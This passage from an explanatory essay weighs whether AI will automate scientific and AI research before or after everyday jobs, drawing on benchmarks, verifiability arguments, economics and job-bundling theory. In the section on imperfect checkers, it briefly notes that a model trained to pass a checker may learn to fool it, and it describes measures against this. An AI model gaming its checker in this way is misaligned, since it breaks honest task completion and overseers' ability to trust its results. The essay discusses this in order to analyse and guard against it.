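This claim doesn't hold for much physical work. An AI researcher or a mathematician can do the whole job at a desk, without lifting a patient, unblocking a sink or driving a van. Erdil's own forecast of December 2024 put plumbing and car repair among the last jobs to be automated, so an AI system that fully replaced an AI researcher could arrive before a robot plumber without contradicting his views. Medical scientists' work overlaps more with physical jobs because they use their hands, but preparing a tissue sample and cleaning a bathroom take different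 skills.

The set argument also shows only that everyday jobs become automatable no later than research jobs, not that they do so much earlier. Suppose the last ability AI acquires is keeping a long project on course, and that running an office takes about as much of this ability as running a laboratory. Then both jobs would become automatable at about the same time. Erdil and Barnett expect a more gradual process, in which waves of automation displace large numbers of workers before AI transforms science. This forecast requires them to assume that most jobs need clearly fewer abilities than research, or the same abilities at a lower level. That is plausible for work in a call centre but less so for work at a busy hotel reception.

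They also argue that research is worth less to the economy than people assume, and that a shortage of computing power would slow AI research even if AI did the thinking. The argument about abilities does not depend on either claim.

### Choosing the question

The argument so far is that research will be automated late because it requires what other jobs require and more. It also requires at least one ability that few other jobs do, which is deciding what is worth finding out. Researchers call this taste.

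David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). They all expected AI to handle coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results. Six stressed that planning is extremely important to a project, although it seems to take little time compared with engineering. One said that if you choose an uninteresting topic, the rest of the project will be uninteresting too.

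Owen also recorded what the researchers thought was holding AI back, and whether they expected it to improve substantially in the next five years.

| Obstacle | Researchers who raised it | Of these, how many expected substantial improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Planning open-ended work | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning over long contexts, such as a whole codebase | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning, such as foreseeing how one design choice affects others | 2 | 0 |
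| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

Eight people are too few for the numbers to mean much, but the reasons they gave are useful. One researcher said much of their work was fixing problems in large computing clusters, and that a model has little to learn this from because published papers never mention those problems. Another thought people need to write the code for a new idea themselves, because the decisions they make while writing it help them work out later what went wrong.

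Two of the eight interviewees expected AI agents to implement experiments from a plain-language description within five years. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected even less. By October 2026, two years after the interviews, leading AI companies were reporting that agents write much of their code and support a rapidly growing number of experiments, as *rTaste* (2026) notes in its introduction. The two optimists therefore look closest to right about coding. The pessimism about novelty looks wrong for mathematics, where AI systems have since solved open problems.

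### Feedback that arrives late

Daniel Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that choosing ideas should be automated later than coding because research involves taste and other intangible skills that "we don't really know how to train for". He expects AI companies to try reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For research, this would mean rewarding the whole chain from idea to code to experiment to result. But good results are rare and come long after the idea.

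To use invented numbers, if a programming exercise takes ten minutes and comes with automatic tests, one copy of a model working around the clock gets feedback more than 50,000 times a year. If a research project takes six months, the model gets feedback twice a year. Companies can run many copies at once, but each research project needs its own experiments, which may use a lot of computing power. Feedback on research is also harder to learn from, because a project involves hundreds of decisions and one disappointing result at the end doesn't show which of them was the mistake. In fields where the importance of a finding takes ten years to become clear, there may be no usable feedback at all.

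In *My Research Process*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda says that people also develop the intuitive part of research taste slowly, through repeated exposure and feedback. He describes it as a quick feeling that a direction is promising or that an odd result matters. A professor may supervise only a few dozen projects in a career, so human taste evidently develops from few examples. Current AI training usually needs far more.

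Paleka expects AI companies to put AI research ahead of other work, and does not conclude that it will be automated last. He lists parts of it that companies can work on directly: turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small failures, spotting bugs and odd data, and watching experiments for trouble. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and companies can either generate many examples with clear rewards or record their own staff doing them. He thinks the difficulty of taste mainly means that people and AI will share research for a while.

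### Can AI learn taste?

In 2026 several groups tried to measure research taste, and their results don't all agree. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, recruited ten researchers to score them, and kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher judged one proposal clearly better. Other researchers agreed with those choices about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did reliably better than chance.

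One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points. This result comes from only 18 pairs, but it suggests that part of the gap is due to a fairly shallow error rather than to judgement.

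Before any discussion, researchers judging the same proposals agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement reached 68 per cent only after they had talked in pairs, and only on judgements they felt strongly confident about. This makes taste harder to train, because judgements on which experts barely agree are mostly noise. It also lowers the standard that AI has to meet, since a model doesn't need to be very good to replace one researcher's first opinion. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so more senior scientists might do better.

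*IdeaTaste* (2026) judged AI research proposals by what scientists later did. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature as of 2025, and the researchers compared these with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose the right topics and methods but rarely the specific approaches that scientists went on to use. This test could underrate good ideas that nobody happened to try, but in a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled. The AI proposals lagged furthest behind the human papers in their expected chance of success.

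Agents also seem to be worse at choosing experiments than at proposing them. In *rTaste*, AI agents read a new paper, suggested follow-up experiments and predicted the results. Their predictions beat a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment they picked as their best was better than the one they had listed first.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) directly challenges Paleka's claim that nobody knows how to train taste. It used citations as a reward to train one model to judge research ideas, and trained another to propose them. The judge still worked on papers from later years and on fields it hadn't trained on. The second model learned from the first one's judgments, so its success depends on citations being a good guide to quality. *TastyBench*, which found leading models quite bad at predicting how fast papers collect citations, suggests that they may not be.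 Citations also reward fashionable topics. And judging papers is different from choosing the next step within a project, which *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) set out to test.

The strongest evidence that some of taste is within reach comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, a fixed problem in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. They defined taste as

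taste multiplier = computing power the expert needs ÷ computing power the model needs,

where both reach the same score and the computing power is what they spend on experiments run one after another. A model that gets there with half the expert's computing power has twice the expert's taste. Since December 2025 the multiplier for leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. If that continued for a year it would mean a sixteenfold rise, though the uncertainty in the estimate (1.7 to 5 months) allows anything from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold. The benchmark has only eight tasks.

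This counts against the researchers Owen interviewed, who said interpreting results is among the hardest parts of research to automate. It is less of a problem for Paleka. In TasteVal the problem is already chosen and each attempt gets a score, so feedback is quick. Models do much worse at deciding whether a question is worth answering, where quick feedback is missing.

### Laboratory work

Physical work causes another delay in the laboratory sciences. Cells grow at their own speed, and a clinical trial takes as long as the treatment does, so an AI system that thinks faster gets its answer only a little sooner. People also have to prepare the samples, even where an instrument does the measuring.

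This supports the view that biology will be automated after mathematics and most desk work, but it is a weaker reason to think biology will come after cleaning or caring. A laboratory can use standard tubes, racks and benches, and its managers can rearrange the room to suit a robot. Cleaners work in many different homes that can't all be rearranged this way, so robots may well be able to work in laboratories first.

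Biologists already use AI for the rest of their work. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists an October 2026 finding that 17 per cent of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model. That is almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Acknowledging a model doesn't show how much it contributed, and some authors who use one probably don't say so.

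### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

Erdil and Barnett's claim is about full automation of the research job, so AI could take over much of research early without contradicting it. Six of the eight researchers Owen interviewed thought that agents able to implement well-defined experiments or fix bugs would substantially affect their work. One estimated that agents able to implement well-defined experiments would automate 60 per cent of their time, but even then the job would not count as fully automated.

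The task list for AI research from Epoch AI is one way to follow this process. Its six groups, according to Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The ratings between 0 and 5 describe a gradual handover:

- At 1, AI is occasionally handy for looking things up or polishing text.
- At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the driving and reviews everything.
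- At 3, it does large chunks under close direction.
- At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves.

Nearly every research task could reach a score of 4 while the researcher was still needed. Epoch AI put the individual scores in a companion document and doesn't identify the lowest ones in its newsletter. But it divided tasks that require taste more finely than the others, because people disagree about them. Its general rule was to split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

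In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over abstract reasoning early. He expected companies to get around the shortage of good data by paying people to produce examples and by generating artificial ones. This prediction fits the argument he later made with Barnett, because they judged that most of a scientist's tasks need more than reasoning. The events of 2026 are consistent with both views. AI systems proved theorems, but when Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November, none met the standard it sets for employees.

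The two claims are hard to reconcile on research taste. Researchers differ enormously in how well they choose problems, and Erdil takes a wide gap between people as a sign that AI will automate a skill early. Paleka and Owen's interviewees would expect AI to automate this skill late, because there is little to learn from and feedback is slow. Erdil and Barnett's table doesn't settle the question, since its closest entry, planning and directing studies, is one of those with doubtful labels. Early benchmarks support Paleka on choosing problems and Erdil on designing experiments, though the evidence on both is less than a year old.

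A more basic objection is that automating research may not require automating everything a researcher does. Several of the medical scientist's 14 tasks, including grant applications, teaching and some of the conferring, exist because science is done by people who need money, successors and permission. A drug company doesn't need a machine that can apply for grants, but it does need someone or something to prepare samples and run trials, so the physical part of the argument still holds for medicine. The objection leaves the argument far weaker for mathematics and much of AI research.

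## What is the case that research will be automated first?

The research-first view relies heavily on the fact that a computer can check a proof or a program, but not whether a patient feels well cared for. AI systems learn fastest when they get immediate feedback, and people can safely use an unreliable system if they can detect and discard its failures. The other arguments are about what AI companies most want to automate, and they apply mainly to AI research.

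### Work that a computer can check

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check a result. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks whose verifiability has little to do with how hard they are. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check. A team of engineers might need years to build a website like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

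Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The link is reinforcement learning, which needs something to score every attempt, so a good checker lets a model practise without people. Wei thinks training works best when:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
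- the score closely follows the real quality
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

A Lean proof has all of these properties except the last, and averaging over many problems partly makes up for that. A program with thorough tests is similar. Preparation can also make a task easier to check. Once someone has written the answer key or the tests, a computer can apply them to any number of attempts, and many copies of a model working at once can make millions of attempts a year.

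Wei sees another advantage for research. Engineers usually worry that a model will fail on examples it wasn't trained on, but a researcher with an important unsolved problem may only need to solve that one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests large numbers of candidate solutions, suits problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. The answer is a discovery even if it helps with nothing else, whereas a robot that has learned to work in one kitchen still has to work in others.

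Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them are easy to check. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few such tasks and can't show how much worse AI is at them. The claim that AI learns checkable tasks faster has better support, because it follows from how AI is trained.

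Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They think the old division between routine and nonroutine tasks now matters less than whether people can measure the work. Their model compares what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result, which gives four zones:

| Zone | Can AI do it cheaply? | Can people afford to check it? | Plausible example |
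|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program with good tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A long market report that nobody has time to check |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Cleaning a kitchen |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a research question that will take ten years to pay off |

The model predicts that pay for complex work will fall towards the cost of computing if the work is easy to measure, even if it used to need a lot of training. This is close to the research-first view, at least for research like formal mathematics. But the model also predicts that competition will push firms to use AI for work they cannot check. If so, the difficulty of checking work may not delay its automation much, and customers will get worse work.

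### Practice in simulation

A November 2026 article in Understanding AI uses an idea from robotics, the sim-to-real gap, to explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics so much more than other professions. The robotics company Figure taught simulated robots to walk by rewarding movements that helped them get around. Figure says it collected years' worth of practice in a few hours and that a real robot could then walk with no further changes.

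Simulation worked less well when researchers used it to teach a robot to hammer a nail. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explains that "the floor doesn't do anything", so it is easy to simulate. A hammer can slip and twist in the hand, and if the simulator gets the forces or friction slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. A rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine is even harder to simulate. For tasks like these, companies have to pay people to demonstrate the work or operate the robots remotely, or put a robot that is still bad at the task to work and let it learn from its mistakes. Both are much slower and more expensive than simulation.

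Code and formal proofs have almost no sim-to-real gap. A program follows the same rules in a training exercise as in a bank, and the proof assistant Lean checks a practice proof the same way as a new one. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at Go by playing millions of games against itself, because the practice games had the same rules as real ones.

Understanding AI argues that office work has a large gap even though it happens on computers, because nearly every profession involves other people. Nobody can write down the rules for how a colleague will react to a proposal in a meeting. An AI company could have a language model play the client who wants "somewhere quiet", but the assistant would then learn to please an imitation client who has only the preferences the model gives her. Homes combine both difficulties, since each contains different objects and the people living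 there disagree about where things go.

This argument separates mathematics and programming from most other work, but not research from everyday work. A biologist can't rely on a simulated cell to learn how a drug affects a real one, just as a robot can't rely on a simulated hammer. AI research falls somewhere between programming and biology, because researchers can test a method on a small model, but a method that helps there may fail on a large one.

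Some office work also looks easier for AI to practise than the article suggests. The article itself reports that the best score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks that end in a document, rose from 47.6 per cent to more than 85 per cent in about a year. AI can practise many tasks on tests like this if the files it is given already include what the client wants.

### One success is enough

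Research also tolerates failure better than most everyday work. On his blog Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes strong-link problems, where the best attempt decides the outcome, from weak-link problems, where the worst part does. Music is a strong-link problem because people listen to the songs they like and ignore the rest. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one bad product can kill someone. *A model of strong link science and peer review* compares strong-link problems to a javelin competition, where only the longest throw counts, and weak-link problems to an obstacle course, where a team has to wait for its weakest member.

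Mastroianni considers science a strong-link problem, since good theories tend to last and bad ones die out. In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Wei says that an AI researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing one seminal work every few years, whereas a football defender can lose a match with a single mistake.

The arithmetic can favour research by a wide margin. Suppose an AI system solves a problem once in every 20 attempts and a perfect checker picks out the successes. The chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is

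1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose a robot does a chore with 60 steps, gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and spoils the chore if it gets any step wrong. Its chance of success is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The system is very likely to solve the problem even though most of its attempts fail. The robot rarely makes a mistake on any one step, but it still spoils almost half its chores. To finish 95 per cent of them, it would have to get more than 999 steps in every 1,000 right.

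Proving a theorem and cleaning a kitchen both take many steps, but a failed proof can be discarded without harm. A system that gets 95 per cent of steps right will complete a 60-step task about once in 20 attempts. This is good enough for a proof, because a checker rejects the other 19 attempts, but a robot cleaner with the same success rate would spoil 19 kitchens out of 20.

Chores are often more forgiving than this, because a robot that notices a mistake can try again. If the robot in the example noticed every mistake and had one more try at each step, it would finish the chore more than 99 per cent of the time. The hard mistakes are those the machine doesn't notice or can't undo, such as giving a patient the wrong pill, so checking matters in everyday work too.

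The research calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which may be wrong. A model that solves 5 per cent of problems might have a small chance on each one, or it might always solve the same one in 20 and never solve the others. In the second case, 60 attempts at a particular problem are hardly better than one.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) shows what repeated attempts might cost. It gave five AI systems one attempt at each of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and the others solved none. Its attempts cost at most $20,400 in total, or about $10,000 per solution, which would pay an American mathematician on the median wage for about 170 hours of work. Mathematicians had given most of the problems a lot of attention for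 decades, so that is cheap. But the test can't show whether more attempts would have solved any of the other 66.

Failed attempts can also be expensive outside mathematics. Testing an idea in AI research takes computing power, so a bad idea that is expensive to rule out does harm even if it is later forgotten. And not all science is a strong-link problem. One of Mastroianni's readers, who uses research papers at work, objected that the quality of ordinary studies matters a great deal because doctors and others act on them. A drug company can tolerate thousands of failed candidates as long as the trial of the drug it sells is sound.

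The strong-link argument weakens the claim that research needs a very broad set of abilities. Wei knows of a top AI researcher who probably couldn't pass a basic coding interview, and says that outstanding ability at one thing makes up for being bad at the rest of the job. But such a researcher usually has colleagues who can code. A research group still needs most of the abilities, even if no single member has them all.

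### When the checker makes mistakes

Few checkers are as good as Lean. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result but also accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If one attempt in 20 is correct, 1,000 attempts produce about 50 correct results and 950 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 50 of the correct results and about 48 of the wrong ones, so only about half of what it accepts is right. In general,

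share of accepted results that are right = *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct and *f* is the share of wrong results that the checker accepts.

Harder problems make this worse. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about 2 per cent of the results the same checker accepts are right. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the proportion of accepted results that are wrong stays the same.

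A second checker would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the original example, only 0.25 per cent of wrong results would pass both, and about 95 per cent of accepted results would be right. But two AI checkers trained on similar text probably miss some of the same errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI creates false confidence.

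People often have to do the final check on AI results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős problems, and human experts then evaluated what was left. This left 13 conjectures. Five seemed to have new solutions, and someone had already solved the other eight.

Having experts check proofs is expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 attempted proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, with two or three referees for each proof. At that rate, 60 attempts at one problem would need at least 120 reviews.

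A model rewarded in training for passing a checker may learn to fool it. Adamczewski and Bloom took precautions against this even with Lean. Their checking program runs separately from the AI system and rejects any proof that changes the statement, redefines a term or adds extra assumptions. A checker for scientific reports or customer emails has far more gaps to exploit.

Checkers also differ in what they miss:

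| Work | Usual check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Lean | Someone must first state the problem in Lean |
| Finding a mathematical object, such as a graph | A program that tests the object | It can't show that no such object exists |
| Software | Automatic tests | Tests miss some faults |
| AI research | The score in an experiment | Large experiments are slow and expensive |
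| Medicine and nutrition | A trial on people | It can take years |
| Reports and essays | A person checks each claim | It can take longer than writing the text |
| Cleaning | Someone looks at the room | Robots can't practise in millions of real rooms |

Even mathematics mostly lacks easy checks of the second kind. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Specially written checking programs also go wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its benchmarks because their checking programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. Lean avoids these difficulties, but a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if it depends on standard results missing from Lean's library.

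A proof can also be correct without being new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, one of which later turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Good checkers are therefore a reason to expect AI to automate formal mathematics and programming, including the programming within AI research, before everyday work. They give little reason to expect AI to automate medicine or nutrition research before office work, some of which is also easy to check. In a web search, for example, clicking on a link shows whether the page exists (*LLM's Verification Problem*, 2026).

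### What AI companies want to automate

AI companies also have reasons to focus on their own research. Oscar Delaney, who has worked at the think tank IAPS and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as OscarD, gave several in a March 2025 reply to Epoch AI.

One argument is that researchers are well paid. Delaney expects the first AI systems that can replace a remote worker to be expensive to run and in short supply, so companies will use them where people earn most. A system that cost $40 an hour would be worth using in place of a mathematician on the median wage of $58.50 but not an executive assistant on $35.70. Top AI researchers earn far more than either. But this argument applies to any highly paid desk job, and Delaney mentions financial trading as another likely target. It also gets weaker as AI becomes cheaper to run.

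AI research is also subject to few laws that require a person to do certain tasks, while many other fields have such laws or probably will. This would lead to AI research being automated before medicine, but not before cleaning or most sales work.

Delaney also argues that AI companies know more about AI research than about any other job, and that they have private records of how their staff do it, such as the history of changes to their code. They can largely choose what to work on, so if they predict that AI research will be automated early, they may help bring that about. He is cautious about these views and says he should probably defer somewhat to Epoch AI's researchers because they have thought about the question more.

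Paleka goes further, claiming that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and works on other jobs only to earn money or attract investment. He expects a year or two in which publicly available models are much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be, because the best engineers are working on research. People in other jobs, such as teachers and novelists, would then notice automation later than AI researchers, but more suddenly.

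AI research gets this priority because improving a model at it can also help to build the next model, whereas improving a model at a task like processing invoices only earns more money. Paleka thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to benefit, because they know what is holding them back and can train their models to fix it.

Whether the feedback keeps getting stronger depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling the research effort makes the software 2.5 times as efficient, the same chips can run 2.5 times as many AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If doubling the effort makes the software only 1.5 times as efficient, each gain is smaller than the last and the process fades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares past software progress with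 the growth in the number of researchers and concludes that the feedback is probably strong enough to speed up progress.

Erdil and Barnett dispute this in an essay for Epoch AI, arguing that research needs experiments as well as ideas. They point out that, of the fields they considered, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, both about three to four times a year. That suggests computing power matters, but they admit it doesn't show how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of it. Even if the feedback faded, companies would have good reason to automate AI research, since a one-off gain would be valuable.

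AI companies badly want to automate coding, and code is also easy to check, so the success of coding agents doesn't show whether incentives or verifiability matter more. Research taste is a better test, because AI companies want to automate it at least as much, but models still seem poor at judging research questions. This suggests wanting to automate a task isn't enough when nobody can check the results. The rapid gains on GDPval also make Paleka's claim about a single priority look exaggerated, unless companies made models better at office tasks mainly to earn money.

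### The money in ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett reply that the largest rewards are outside research. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to research paid for by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett estimate from another study that public research added about as much. Together, private and public research account for about 20 per cent of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening (giving workers more and better equipment), and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

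Firms also keep little of what their research is worth, because competitors and customers get most of the benefit. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an AI company looking for revenue should automate ordinary work.

They also expect this to increase growth more. On their figures, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, around five times the effect of 1 per cent more research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain why broad automation could have such a large effect. Companies can build more AI workers but can't create more people, so a growing economy could pay for a rapidly growing workforce, which would make it grow faster again.

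These figures may undercount research, because its benefits spread to other firms, industries and countries, often decades later, and statisticians can't easily trace them. Some of the growth credited to equipment also depends on research, because firms invest in new machines when inventions make them worth buying. In the standard textbook model of growth, counting this effect would raise the contribution of research from 0.4 to about 0.7 percentage points a year, or roughly a third of the total.

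Erdil and Barnett accept that undercounting is plausible but doubt that it changes the conclusion. They calculate that even if research caused all the growth in productivity that extra labour and equipment don't explain, 1 per cent more research spending would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, half the effect of 1 per cent more labour. They agree that a technology that automated only research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but claim that broad automation would be worth even more.

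The point that firms keep little of the value of their discoveries is weakest for AI research. A company that finds a better way to train models can profit without selling the discovery, by keeping it secret and using it straight away, including in its own research.

We can't tell from these figures which work will be easier to automate. Cleaners, for example, earn far more in total than mathematicians, but AI became good at proving theorems first. To judge which work will be easier, Erdil and Barnett rely on a separate argument about the range of abilities that research needs.

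## Why does automating most of a job's tasks not automate the job?

Supporters of the research-first and research-last views both judge work by its tasks, asking how easily a computer can check them or how many abilities they require. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that a job is best protected when its tasks depend closely on one another, and that difficulty protects it very little. Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* that when asked which jobs AI will take first, Garicano points to chess, which computers mastered early even though people can study it all their lives and still play badly.

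Their test is to remove one task and ask whether the rest of the job still works. A truck driver comes close to having only one task, because other people load the truck and plan the route. Garicano calls this a clean job and thinks regulation is its main protection from automation. A bank manager who looks after small businesses has a messier job. AI can research a client's finances well, but the manager uses that research in the meeting with the client, so the bank can't easily give the research to anyone else.

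Radiologists are the best-known case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training as radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating them on some benchmarks. But radiologists also talk to patients, decide on treatment with surgeons, train junior doctors and sign the diagnosis. Garicano told Yascha Mounk that they spend only 30 per cent of their time looking at scans. Garicano (2025) reports in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels in 2025.

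Truck driving also shows a limit of the test. The job is clean by Garicano's standard, yet for decades no machine could drive in traffic. The test helps predict what happens to a job once AI can do one of its tasks, but not when AI will be able to do it.

### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job as a bundle of two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone and leave the worker with the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. If that cost is low, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over the task and narrows the job. Employment then falls unless lower prices attract many more customers. If it is high, the bundle is strong, and the worker keeps both tasks and does the job better with AI's help.

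As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bank manager earns $60 an hour and spends three hours researching a client before each meeting, which costs the bank $180. An AI system does the research for $5. If she can take in its report in 15 minutes, the bank saves $160 per client. But if she has to spend two and a half hours going through the accounts herself to answer the client's questions, the bank saves only $25, and one bad meeting could cost more than that.

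The reasoning comes from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because arranging everything through the market is expensive. Garicano and his co-authors apply the idea to single jobs. In a talk that Coy describes in *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano imagined a historian who knew everything about 13 May 1775 and nothing else. She would waste so much time consulting the experts on 12 May and 14 May that her specialisation would not be worth it.

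In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano lists three things that make a bundle stronger:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A customer calls about a simple bug and turns out to have a serious problem with the account. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm that uses AI said that switching back and forth between AI and people would cost too much.
- **Spillovers.** A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
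- **Shared responsibility.** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell whose mistake it was. Banks and regulators want someone to blame.

The tasks in a travel agent's job were only weakly bundled. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved into planning trips for richer clients, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87 to 99 per cent of the private-sector average between 2000 and 2025. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent chance of automation in 2013, but the occupation is officially projected to grow by 5 per cent up to 2034, while the number of bookkeeping clerks is projected to fall by 6 per cent.

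These cases fit the theory, but Garicano classified them after seeing how they turned out, so they are a weak test of it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that there is still little direct evidence on how AI changes which tasks people do together within real projects.

### How a research job does on the test

Most research jobs involve tasks that are hard to predict. If a biologist's cells die overnight, the cause might be contamination, a faulty incubator or a bad idea, and she can't know in advance whether she will need to do lab work, run statistics or call a supplier. Doing one task also often helps with another. For example, a researcher who wrote the code for an experiment can more easily work out what went wrong.

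Research projects differ in how much they need a person to take responsibility. Someone has to answer for a clinical trial, but hardly anyone needs to answer for a proof that Lean has accepted. Running a medical laboratory therefore resembles one of Luis Garicano's examples of a messy job, head of engineering at a factory. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), he says that the head of engineering has to decide whom to hire and which machines to buy, then negotiate with the workers and her superiors. He also lists proofs, textbooks and syntax there as the kind of knowledge that AI makes cheap.

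His 2025 paper helps explain the difference by describing a "packaging cost", which is what it takes to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt. This includes specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. Mathematicians have often done much of this already, since a conjecture is a precise statement and Lean can check the proof. Nobody has done it for a question such as why a drug harms some patients, and working out how to ask it properly may be a large part of the research.

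Finding proofs therefore looks like a task that AI can easily remove from a mathematician's job, leaving a narrower job of teaching, explaining and applying results. Garicano gave a similar example in the talk that Coy describes. A graduate student had told him that AI would let her finish a PhD in ten days instead of four years. He replied that everyone else could do the same, so a thesis of that standard was no longer worth as much.

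Everyday jobs differ just as much. Emptying a bin doesn't make a cleaner better at wiping a table, so her tasks form a weak bundle, and her job is safe mainly because robots are clumsy. A receptionist's job is messy because every visitor wants something different. Garicano thinks a kiosk could still replace her, because the job demands little thinking. He concludes that messiness protects a job only if the job is also cognitively difficult. This is a large concession, since he also says that difficulty offers little protection, and it suggests that research, which is often both messy and difficult, has some protection.

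### What if AI can do the whole bundle?

The theory's main weakness is that most of the reasons for keeping tasks together don't require a human to do them. A radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient, but an AI system might too. An AI system that proposes an idea, writes the code and runs the experiment also keeps what it learned along the way and doesn't have to brief a colleague. Strong links between tasks make it hard to automate only part of a job, but they are also a reason to give the whole job to a system that can do every part.

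*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) describes Garicano's idea of an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can do the work alone and replaces people instead of helping them. Messier jobs have a higher threshold, so on this account messiness delays automation but doesn't rule it out.

AI may also weaken the bundling of tasks into jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that choose how to divide tasks into jobs. Broad jobs require more skill, while narrow jobs require more hand-offs, during which somebody waits. If AI takes over a difficult task and leaves the worker only to check the result, the firm can hire someone less skilled, whose waiting time costs less, so it has less reason to keep the tasks together. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI could change how tasks are grouped into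 jobs without automating any of them, just by reducing the context that people lose when they pass work on.

Gans also shows that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the jobs of the less expert workers who used to do the automated task. In a laboratory, for example, the professor might keep her job while her assistants lose theirs.

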